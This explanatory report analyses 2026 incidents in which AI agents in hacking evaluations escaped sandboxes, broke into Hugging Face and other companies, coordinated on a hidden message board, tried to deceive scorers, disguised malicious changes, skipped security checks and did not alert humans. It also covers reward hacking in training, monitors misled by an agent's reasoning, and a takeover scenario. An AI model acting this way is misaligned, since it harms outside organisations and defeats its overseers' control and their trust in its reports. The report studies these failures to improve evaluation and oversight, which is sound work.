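An agent's reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic tried one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1 per cent of the agent's actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 case, but Anthropic already knew about that case, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the search would find an unfamiliar case with similar reasoning.

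Victims can't be relied on to report intrusions either. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion. In the system that Opus 4.7 attacked, the agent found user accounts that seemed to come from somebody else's capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. Those agents may have been from the other three runs of the same test. If they belonged to somebody else, their intrusion into the company may still be unreported.

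Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that before the summer the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour. Irregular is also investigating, and Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* reports that Irregular will publish a white paper. Irregular tests models for more than one developer, so a fault in how it connects its environments could also affect other developers' tests.

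After Anthropic's first report, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". AISI's incident makes a coincidence less likely, but disclosures from three organisations that checked for such incidents can't show how often they happen elsewhere, because developers that keep no transcripts or never search them will have nothing to disclose.

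METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's cases, with access to transcripts from outside the periods in which they occurred, so it could find intrusions that Anthropic missed. METR's November 5 report on Anthropic is from a separate project on how the company uses AI in its own research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains. AISI also plans to have METR review its incident, but even two thorough reviews would cover only organisations that had already disclosed incidents.

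## Why do agents go beyond the task they were given?

OpenAI's agents had a rule about which flaw to use, Anthropic's agents relied on a false statement about the internet, and AISI's agents had no stated limits on what they could do online. All three groups of agents acted against real systems, so no single fault in the prompt explains every case. OpenAI attributes its incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and traces some of the behaviour to training. Most of the evidence for these causes comes from OpenAI's review of its own records.

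### How training rewards a workaround

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. In a common version of the method, the adjustment for each attempt is proportional to this difference:

score of the attempt − average score of all attempts at the task

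Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task, and the grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If 30 attempts pass honestly and 2 pass by a shortcut, the average score is 0.32. Training encourages each pass by its score minus the average, 0.68, so the honest passes together get 15 times as much encouragement as the shortcuts. Now suppose the task is broken and nobody can pass it honestly. The average falls to 0.02, each of the two shortcuts gets 0.98, and no other attempt is encouraged. Training on a broken task can therefore teach a model to cheat even if it rarely tries to.

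The score applies to the whole attempt, so training also makes the actions that came before the shortcut more likely. These may include searching the machine and testing what the model could reach. If the developer later closes the shortcut, the model may still search.

OpenAI found cases like this in its training records. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to a hidden copy and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, then copied the original code into its answer. It received a reward for this, which reinforced the behaviour.

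Another agent had to publish a post on a test social media site with an update time of noon on April 22, 2025. The site gave it no way to set the time, so the task resembled the broken task in the invented example. The agent searched its environment and found that its browser had far more privileges than it needed. It then took full control of the machine and changed the time, and it too received a reward.

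OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it hard to find them all. It also points out that developers often want agents to discover shortcuts. A grader that penalised every unexpected method would also penalise useful ones.

According to OpenAI's review of the models' written reasoning, cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Out-of-bounds probing of the infrastructure also increased during part of one run used to train the research model. Rewarding workarounds would produce such an increase, but the model might also have probed more because it was getting better at noticing openings, or because later tasks contained more of them. OpenAI reports no comparison run without rewarded workarounds, so the trend is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

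Outsiders have not been able to check either. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training produced the behaviour, and METR could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more direct test that METR wants, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and observe how the model's behaviour changes. If the model largely stopped probing once the rewarded workarounds were removed from its training, the case that they caused the probing would be much stronger.

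### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Two sets of experiments from 2025 suggest how training on acts like copying a hidden library might make very different acts, such as breaking into a company, more likely.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of gaming a grader in small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. After this training, the models gamed graders in new settings. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to graders, such as trying to avoid being shut down.

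In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used conditions closer to real training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where it could use them. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious people and to sabotage work. In one test, it tried to weaken code meant to detect cheating about 12 per cent of the time. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

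That last result suggests that the effect depends partly on how the model interprets what it is rewarded for. A model that learns that a shortcut is allowed in one setting may behave quite differently elsewhere from one that learns that rules don't matter as long as it passes. Neither team studied OpenAI's research model, and both deliberately set up the cheating. Their results make it plausible, but don't show, that rewarded shortcuts contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

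### When the task can't be done

An agent with an impossible task runs out of legitimate things to try. The agent that started the main message board, for example, had to exploit a flaw whose output the target program discarded. METR explains why agents in ExploitGym then turn to the network. The targets are existing programs, so an agent often thinks of downloading another version or looking online for instructions, and the package service is its nearest route to either.

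OpenAI reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These make up only 22 per cent of the benchmark. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group gives the difference per task:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) = 0.00470 / 0.00010 ≈ 47

The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss any given never-solved task as any given solved one. If the 93 per cent counts each task once, the agents discussed at most 213 tasks, and models had solved at most 15 of those.

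The ratio is large, but it's a correlation within one benchmark. An agent that solves its task can submit the answer and stop, which gives it less time to find the board. Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, so the ratio doesn't separate the effect of impossibility from that of difficulty. The agents also influenced one another through the board, so a few active agents could have brought in others with the same tasks.

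Impossible tasks also can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI started at least 20,000 runs. If it spread them evenly across tasks, about 4,400 agents had a task that was never solved. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so at least 73 per cent of the agents with a never-solved task did not use it. AISI also saw misbehaviour on solvable tasks.

Still, two of Anthropic's four cases began after the agent had lost its target, and some of AISI's agents had a task that looked unsolvable. A proper experiment would randomly assign agents to two versions of the same task, one with a flaw that makes it impossible and one with that flaw repaired, and give them the same budget. The difference in out-of-scope actions would measure the effect of impossibility.

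### Time to keep looking

How long an agent works depends on the budget the evaluator sets and on the model's persistence, meaning its tendency to keep using that budget. OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow, and found that agents that could work for longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board. Its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and the longer they worked, the more often they turned to forbidden methods.

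A larger budget can make an agent more likely to break a rule at some point, even if the agent never becomes more reckless. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance in each hour of trying a forbidden route. Its chance of doing so at least once in n hours is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 2 per cent for a two-hour run and 38 per cent for a 48-hour run. To establish that agents become more willing to break rules as they get frustrated, OpenAI would have to show that the hourly rate rises among agents that are still working and haven't yet broken a rule. Its overall participation rates don't show this.

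According to METR, the agent that founded the main board had been able to write entries to the shared service for about seven hours before it used one to ask for help. The two-hour time limit in Wang and colleagues' main experiment would have ended the run first. But other agents had already started a smaller board by then, so a shorter limit for this one agent would not have prevented all communication.

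Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, discusses another OpenAI case in which a model got past its sandbox restrictions to submit code to a public project. Earlier models had stopped when they met the same kind of restriction. The newer one, which OpenAI had designed to work on its own for much longer, kept trying until it succeeded. This fits the persistence explanation, but it is a single case that OpenAI reported about its own model, and the newer model probably differed from the earlier ones in skill as well as persistence.

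An agent's persistence also varies from test to test, so an evaluator can't measure it with only one. Claude Opus 4.7 gave up early on ExploitGym tasks, but in Anthropic's test it kept trying for about 1,800 actions before it turned to a real company.

### Messages from other agents

Just before an agent found the first way into Hugging Face's systems on July 11, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share then rose quickly to more than 90 per cent. METR quotes one agent that recognised the attack as out of scope but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

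Some agents acted on requests. METR's AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified 25 as responding to an assignment or a division of labour. Others faced pressure, including one that had promised to shut down its own target as an experiment, which would almost certainly make the agent fail. When it tried to delay the shutdown by two hours, another agent pressed it to keep its word. It appears to have agreed, though METR could not confirm that it shut the target down.

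Messages on the board could also discourage harmful actions. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset from an account the agents had broken into, and asked the other agents on the board for consent. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The first agent dropped the plan, but such vetoes rarely stopped anything important.

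The 90 per cent figure covers only agents that had already found the board and stayed on it for hours. These may have been the agents most willing to cheat, so we can't infer from the figure how an ordinary agent would respond to such messages.

They may also have behaved alike because most were copies of the same model. The agent that founded the main board did not know that other agents had created a smaller one five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. If copies of a model reach the same idea without talking to each other, some of the rush to attack Hugging Face could have come from a disposition they shared. A new opportunity could have brought it out with little persuasion.

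Training may have prepared the agents to work together. OpenAI trains its models to exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid or a test. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to use the same place. Training reinforced this behaviour. In one training run behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have, increased sharply.

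The research model had trained while the original message board and its route to the internet were available. This could explain why its agents recognised the new board so quickly in July and accepted work from strangers. METR suggests a simpler reason for the quick recognition: copies of one model with similar tasks already share most of the context they need to understand a short message.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by placing new agents in identical sandboxes with different boards. One board might be empty, one might contain technical information but no requests, and one might contain requests to join an attack. If many agents attacked after reading the information alone, the opportunity to attack would matter more than the requests. The evaluator could then compare models with and without the collaboration training to see whether it made the requests more persuasive.

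### What the instructions did and didn't prevent

Ambiguity is a poor explanation for the July case, though it may explain some of the other organisations' cases. The July prompt limited agents to the specified flaw, and METR found no agent that decided hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote that its user had authorised only the target server.

The form of the rule may have mattered more. It was a warning in the prompt that agents would fail if they used another method. An agent that is mainly trying to pass can treat that warning as a description of the scorer and try to hide the forbidden method. Much of the work on the board fits this reading, because the agents already had correct flags and were trying to make them look legitimate. If they had known that OpenAI's scorer wasn't checking their methods, they would have had much less reason to attack anyone.

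The incident suggests that a rule backed only by a lower score is weak protection against an agent that expects to deceive the scorer. This doesn't mean evaluators should drop such rules, since an agent with no rule against a shortcut has even less reason to avoid it. The absence of OpenAI's production system prompt probably mattered a great deal too.

### Was it the sandbox or the model?

Many security practitioners blame OpenAI's sandbox. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026) relays several of their comments from the technology site TechCrunch. Martin Boone, a security researcher, thinks the incident looks like human error and expects an isolated test environment to have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams, another security specialist, calls it a huge failure of control by OpenAI.

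Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames OpenAI's security design. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared component with network access. Makers of web browsers and similar software assume that an attacker will eventually break out of a sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. Horatau argues that OpenAI failed to make that assumption about a model trained to find and exploit flaws. WeLiveSecurity (2026) also calls the incident a human failure and rejects the idea that the attack was too fast for anyone to stop. The decision in June to let a misbehaving run continue supports that view.

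These criticisms explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried. On May 8, the agent tried to get through the barrier to the internet, and the barrier held. Horatau also draws too sharp a distinction by treating the escapes as an operational failure rather than a result about AI capability. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package service, so the same sandbox might well have contained a less capable model.

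In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the idea of an AI going rogue. He argues that this language shifts attention away from OpenAI, because people decided to switch off the safeguards and the system followed its prompt. He is right about the safeguards, but his claim that the system followed its prompt is harder to reconcile with METR's account, since the prompt restricted the agents to a method that most of them had abandoned. Blaming the model's dispositions doesn't excuse OpenAI either, because OpenAI also trained the model.

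Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, focus on those dispositions. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would remove its cause. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) calls the incident both a major security failure and an example of a model granting a wish in a way nobody wanted.

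The two explanations are compatible because a break-in needs several things to happen together. Its probability in one run can be written as a product:

P(break-in) = P(opening) × P(attempt, given an opening) × P(success, given an attempt)

Either a perfect sandbox or a perfectly behaved model would have prevented the attack, so each side can truthfully say that the cause it points to was necessary. AISI's tests offer some evidence that models differ in how likely they are to go beyond their task, since every agent had internet access but five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action.

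The causes also reinforced each other. The weak sandbox in May let agents in training find a message board and a way to get online. If training rewarded any attempts that used them, that weakness helped form the disposition that later led agents to attack the sandbox. A repair in July would then close the opening but not undo what the model had already learned.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare and unexpected combination of events. The scale of the coordination was unusual, but most of the behaviour had been seen before. On May 13, an agent in training couldn't find a file it needed, guessed that the exercise might come from Hugging Face, and tried to get the file with a login token that a user had exposed online. On July 1, according to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj told a conference that models might try to take full control of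 a system in an overzealous attempt to help. METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers by May 2026, including escapes from sandboxes and fabricated results. We can't calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many runs had no incident, but they make it hard to call the underlying behaviour unexpected.

Even a rare event becomes likely when a developer runs enough agents. If one agent in 10,000 would start such a message board, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one doing so in 20,000 runs would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. In July, one agent starting a board was enough, because the others then joined in through it.

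The main remaining dispute is over which fix matters most. For a hacking test, the sandbox is the first priority, because nobody can yet show that a model will never try to leave it. But customers deliberately give agents access to the internet and to their own accounts, and a better test sandbox does not restrain agents there.

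## Did the agents have goals of their own?

When a customer gives an agent internet access and a set of passwords, the agent's goals largely determine what it does with them. The July incident offers unusually good evidence about these goals, because METR could compare what hundreds of agents did with what they wrote at the time. Most of them seem to have wanted to pass the test by whatever means would work. Many also helped other agents pass, and some gave up their own runs to do so.

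A goal in this sense is whatever best predicts what an agent will do when its circumstances change. An agent can have such a goal without having feelings or being conscious.

### What each goal predicts

An agent's goal in ExploitGym might be to exploit the specified flaw, as instructed. It might also be only to get a passing score, or to help the other agents it has met. The agent might also seek access and resources, such as passwords and machines, because they would help with any of these goals.

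Access sought for that reason is an instrumental goal, meaning one that an agent pursues because it serves another goal. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, since both are useful for almost any goal. Stealing many passwords is therefore weak evidence that an agent has an unusual final goal. An agent that seeks access only as a means should stop seeking it once it is no longer useful.

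Training can also give an agent a goal that nobody intended. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues used the term goal misgeneralisation for cases in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far end. The reward was correct, but during training, going to the end had led to the reward just as well as going to the coin. A model that learns to cheat because its grader rewarded cheating is a different case, since the reward itself was wrong.

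The possible goals predict different behaviour in three situations that the July agents faced:

| Goal | The agent can calculate the correct flag | The agent believes it can no longer pass | A break-in can't help with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task as asked | Keeps working on the flaw | Reports that it is stuck | Never attempts one |
| Get a passing score | Submits the flag once it expects to pass | Has no reason to continue | Stops |
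| Help other agents | Shares the method | Continues to help | Stops, unless others need it |
| Gain access for its own sake | Keeps collecting access | Keeps collecting access | Keeps collecting access |

### Answers, or a way past the scorer?

In its first public statement, OpenAI said that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to ExploitGym, and had looked for secret information they could use to cheat. Its later technical report gives much the same motive. This is consistent with Hugging Face's finding, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that the only customer assets the agents accessed were ExploitGym and CyberGym solutions in five datasets.

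METR concludes that most agents were more interested in how the scorer worked. It had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11, and tag each reason the agents gave. An agent could have several tags.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
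| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two tags. When the analysts picked one main motive for each agent, they classed about 60 per cent as wanting to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent as wanting solutions or records. Nobody at METR had time to check the tags in detail, and the tag for solutions or records is ambiguous, because a record of another agent's run could show both how it attacked the target and how that attempt was scored. The search for Hugging Face credentials began with such a case on July 9, when the agent that had founded the main message board found a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym and asked on the board whether anyone had a login.

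The agents' situation supports METR's reading better than the tags do. The agents could already calculate the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal flags. Most of the tasks they discussed had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and many agents were confident that theirs was impossible, in which case there was no proper solution to steal. They still believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. A worked attack from another run could have helped an agent whose task was solvable, so OpenAI's account is probably incomplete rather than wrong.

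Neither account describes agents that wanted to do the task as asked, but that goal does seem to have had some influence at first. In the early hours of the main board, most messages were about finding valid solutions. As the task came to look hopeless, the agents turned to pursuing the score instead, and by July 10 most messages were about ways to deceive the scorer or replace the target with an easier one.

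Many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find hidden records of earlier attempts at its task, and thought that even failed ones might contain something new. It added that, with its large budget, it "can help broader ecosystem".

### Access with no immediate use

Two-thirds of the 100 agents mentioned infrastructure or credentials. Some of the access that agents gained had an obvious purpose, such as a better internet connection, but METR couldn't identify a purpose for some of it. On July 13, for example, agents regained administrator credentials for OpenAI's package service, and METR doesn't know whether or how they used them.

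This is roughly what an instrumental goal would produce, since the agents didn't know in advance which system would hold something useful. The behavior of one of the main coordinators also fits this explanation. It hoped that Hugging Face's network might be connected to the machines running the ExploitGym targets, and sent other agents to look. They found no connection, and the coordinator appeared to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

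When Hugging Face shut the agents out, some of those still running recorded that their credentials had stopped working, and one told the others that this line of work was dead. Another considered replacing an expired token but waited instead. In these few cases, the agents showed no sign of valuing access for its own sake. The takeover of OpenAI's research machines on July 19 might be a better test because the access was so extensive, but METR had no transcripts from that day.

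OpenAI does give a motive for one earlier attack on its own systems, in which agents tried to get a program they controlled to run in place of an official test target. OpenAI says they were trying to complete the exploit task, so here too they sought access as a means to an end.

### Giving up a run to help others

An agent gains nothing by passing a test if the result isn't used to train it, so even an agent that only seeks a high score is acting on a habit from training. Such a habit doesn't explain why some of the July agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances and could benefit only other agents.

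METR found that agents in one project tried to learn how the scorer worked by arranging for information about it to reach the board after they had submitted their answers. An agent stops running when it submits, so these agents could never use what they helped discover. Other agents volunteered for experiments that shut down their own targets or risked crashing their machines. One announced such an experiment and never reported back, and within ten minutes the others were warning against repeating it.

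The agent that first proposed the scorer project acted as a score-seeker would when its own turn came. It put the chance that its calculated flag was right at over 90 per cent. It estimated that its planned experiment had a less than 5 per cent chance of helping and a more than 10 per cent chance, perhaps more than 20, of spoiling its result. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

Another agent chose differently, although it had a very large budget left. It had already seen its calculated flag and, like many others, believed the scorer would disqualify it for that. After some urging from other agents, it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Recruiters looked for volunteers who were in this position or had little budget left, and told them they had nothing to lose.

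Having nothing to lose makes a sacrifice cheap, but it doesn't supply a reason to make one. The agent's decision can be written as a simple sum:

value of the sacrifice = w × (extra passes for other agents) − (own chance of passing)

Here w is how much the agent values another agent's pass relative to its own. For a pure score-seeker w is zero, so it gains nothing from the sacrifice and may lose by it. In an invented example, an experiment raises the chance of passing by 5 percentage points for each of 300 other agents, which adds 15 expected passes. An agent with a w of 0.01 would value those passes at 0.15, so it would volunteer if its own chance of passing was below 15 per cent. A slight concern for others is therefore enough to explain why an agent that thinks it has already failed would make the sacrifice.

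The source of the concern is less clear. The research model's training in collaboration may have taught it to help any agent it met, not only those that people had assigned it to work with, which would be goal misgeneralisation. The agents may also have treated requests from the board as instructions. Or they may have counted a pass by any copy of themselves as a success, which would make the sacrifice a kind of score-seeking on behalf of the model. Some volunteers also responded to pressure. The agent that another had pressed to keep its promise wrote about both fairness and the value of the information to others.

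METR describes several of these sacrifices but gives no total. It noticed no agents that took the group's help while working only for themselves, and explicit trades of favours were rare. This suggests that helpfulness was common. Only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned it as a reason for joining the attack, but the tags cover only the decision to join.

### What the agents knew, and whom they told

Agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was out of scope, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. METR based this on scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't say what share of agents recognised the problem. But the examples are clear enough to show that the agents didn't all misunderstand the scope, and they are hard to reconcile with the agents wanting to do the task as asked.

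A few agents held back, at least in part. One saw another agent's uploads to Hugging Face, judged them malicious and stayed out of the attack. Another gained the ability to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to use it, but kept using stolen credentials to look around. The agent that vetoed the email to a dataset's owner had also posted the stolen user credentials and found the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

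METR also scanned all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human. The scan flagged 10 transcripts, but only 3 to 6 of them, less than half a per cent of the total, showed an agent actually considering it. None of those agents sent an alert. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another, looking at evidence of a serious breach, wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment of a leaked private key.

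The agents stayed silent about the attack partly because OpenAI had given them no obvious person to contact. But they got into several companies' systems and asked strangers for access to their datasets, so they could also have searched for a way to report it, and METR saw no agent do this.

An agent seeking a score and an agent helping other agents would both have had reason to stay silent, since an alert would have ended their work. Attempts to hide from people would be more worrying. The agents often planned ways round automated security checks, usually because a check blocked their next step, but METR found very little reasoning about avoiding human attention. The clearest exceptions were the harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face. An agent with long-term plans of its own would have had more reason to hide, so the scarcity of such reasoning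 is some evidence against such plans, though METR warns that its scans could have missed a few serious cases.

### How far to trust the written reasons

Nearly all of this evidence comes from what the agents wrote, and an agent's stated reason may not be what caused its action. For this reason, Anthropic had to withdraw its claim that Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation.

The July agents probably didn't write their reasoning to mislead whoever might read it. They worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their commands, but METR found no attempt to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all. Even if the agents reported their reasons sincerely, they could still have been wrong about why they acted.

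The 100 agents were also not a random sample. By the time they joined, the attack was well under way and agents on the board had agreed on reasons for it, so many may have repeated what they had just read. The few agents that started the search for credentials matter more for explaining what caused the attack, but the counts don't show their reasons separately. The AI analysts also tended to side with the agents they described, which could have inflated the count for helping others, the most flattering motive on the list.

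Most of the transcripts came from the research model, so the findings may not apply to models without its training in persistence and collaboration. METR doesn't report the motives of Sol's agents separately, so readers can't compare them with the research model's, even within the incident.

### Cotra's warning and the replies

At the end of August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion, speaking for herself. She had expected to find agents stealing answers. Six months earlier, the typical published case of reward hacking was a single agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted individual runs. Cotra thinks this is more than halfway from the earlier cases to an AI takeover.

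In the scenario she fears, agents would first keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company. She thinks leading models will probably be capable of this within about six months. The group would then weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models, while the company handed them more and more of its work. Once governments also depended on such systems, the agents could take power. She accepts that the July agents made little effort to hide from people, but argues that later ones might try harder, so the next warning may be harder to notice.

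One reader asked how a takeover could happen so soon, since most of the obvious means, such as robot armies, wouldn't exist in six months. Another answered that the six months apply only to the first step. A third doubted that "rogue" was the right word for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task, where communication and concealment happened to help.

That last objection fairly describes most of the evidence, but it doesn't defeat Cotra's argument, which doesn't require agents to want power for its own sake. Agents that only want to pass could still benefit from controlling the systems that watch them. Her scenario does require a goal that survives the end of a run. A wish to help other agents survives, unlike a wish for one's own passing score, which ends when the scorer has finished. The founder of the board did hand its notes to a successor with the same task and a larger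 budget. The sacrifices are therefore more important to her case than the break-in. "More than halfway" remains an impression, because nobody has a way to measure the distance.

OpenAI interprets the incident more narrowly, as a by-product of test-taking, mostly by a prototype. It argues that its product safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe, but accepts that persistence can make a model's misbehaviour worse and that containment has to improve as models do. The safeguards are reassuring for customers but do less to address Cotra's scenario, which takes place inside a company where agents may run without them.

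### Experiments that could separate the goals

The July records can't show how much each goal contributed, because one action often served several goals. Evaluators could find out by running controlled experiments on a sealed network with imitation companies as possible victims.

The most direct test would be to tell a random half of the agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If METR is right that the agents attacked mainly to deceive the scorer, most of that half should submit a calculated flag and stop, and far fewer should attack anyone. If they attacked as often as the other half, deceiving the scorer couldn't have been the main motive.

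An evaluator could test whether an agent cares about other agents by guaranteeing that it passes, leaving it running, and having copies of the same model, other models, or people ask it for help. An agent that cared only about its score would gain nothing by responding. If the agent helped only its copies, that would support the idea that it treats their success as its own. If it helped anyone who asked, its training in collaboration would be a better explanation.

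To test whether agents want access for its own sake, the evaluator would plant credentials in the imitation companies. Some agents would learn that the credentials couldn't help with the test, and the evaluator would count how many of them collected the credentials anyway. In another comparison, the evaluator would give half the agents a working contact for reporting problems. If those agents reported problems much more often, the lack of a contact would explain much of the July agents' silence.

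Evaluators need a separate test of whether an agent's written reasons drove its decision. They could remove the agent's remarks about helping others from a transcript and rerun the model from that point, as Anthropic did when it edited what its agents had seen. If just as many reruns ended in a sacrifice, the remarks probably weren't driving the decision. To be sure, evaluators would also have to remove the messages that prompted those remarks.

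Researchers can run all of these tests on other models now, but no one can test the explanation on the agents that did most of the damage unless OpenAI reopens the research model.

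## How can evaluators measure and reduce out-of-scope action?

Evaluators have begun to run sealed tests with imitation victims, mostly to measure how often agents attack them. They should report both how often the agent completes its task within scope and how often it attempts an out-of-scope action when it has the chance. Ordinary benchmarks report only the first, so two models that each pass 40 per cent of the tasks look the same even if one attacks outside systems in one run in ten and the other in one run in a thousand.

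Evaluators should measure the rate of out-of-scope action in the same runs as the success rate within scope, and should count attempts as well as successful break-ins. Suppose a new prompt cuts out-of-scope attempts from 10 to 1 per cent. If success within scope falls only from 40 to 38 per cent, the prompt has done little harm to the agent's performance. If it falls to 5 per cent, the prompt may have reduced out-of-scope attempts only by making the agent give up.

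### Planted targets and simulated victims

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with honeypots, tempting targets that evaluators plant to see whether an agent attacks them. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag in the software around the real target. The test has two honeypot services, one of which imitates an internal store of software packages. Breaking into either takes about as much work as an easier ExploitGym task, so an agent is unlikely to do it by accident.

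At maximum reasoning effort without cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on a planted service in 55.4 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In its launch announcement, OpenAI gives Sol's rate as 48 per cent, perhaps because that figure covers other effort settings.

Astra solved its assigned task in 1.3 per cent of runs, so it was doing at least some work. An agent that stopped immediately would also never attack a honeypot, so evaluators need to know whether an agent kept trying. On tasks this hard, the success rate is barely enough to distinguish a persistent agent from one that gives up early. Adding some tasks of moderate difficulty would help.

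OpenAI built the test after the July incident. It says it did not create honeypots in training to match the test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra's result of zero is therefore some evidence that the training carried over to a new situation. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't establish how Astra would treat other limits.

AISI's simulation gave a very different result. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) used an automated pipeline to write varied hacking scenarios, each with a target described as in scope. AISI measured how often models targeted anyone else, such as the maintainers of open-source software. In the scenarios, internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Other language models wrote the response to every command, so nothing the agent sent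 reached a real person or system.

AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through malicious code planted in software the target uses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

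Two more OpenAI tests help put these rates in context. In one, an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. In the other, agents encountered an access error or a policy warning during office work, and the evaluators recorded whether the agents tried to get round it.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
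|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted service in ExploitGym | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra behaves better than Sol in OpenAI's three tests and worse in AISI's simulation. Both results can be right, because a model may have learned to leave nearby infrastructure alone without learning to do the same for strangers on the internet. A developer that ran only one kind of test would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

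The choice of scenarios may also have affected the comparison. AISI selected 10 that most often led Astra to act out of scope. If the 29.2 per cent comes from those 10, that would explain why AISI found the behaviour in only 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, in another set. It would also bias the comparison against Astra, since AISI might have left out scenarios in which Sol acted out of scope more often. A fairer method would include scenarios that lead any of the models to act out of scope, then measure all the models in new runs.

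In these simulations, a language model also writes the imaginary victims' responses, so the rates are better evidence of what a model would try than of whether it could fool a real maintainer.

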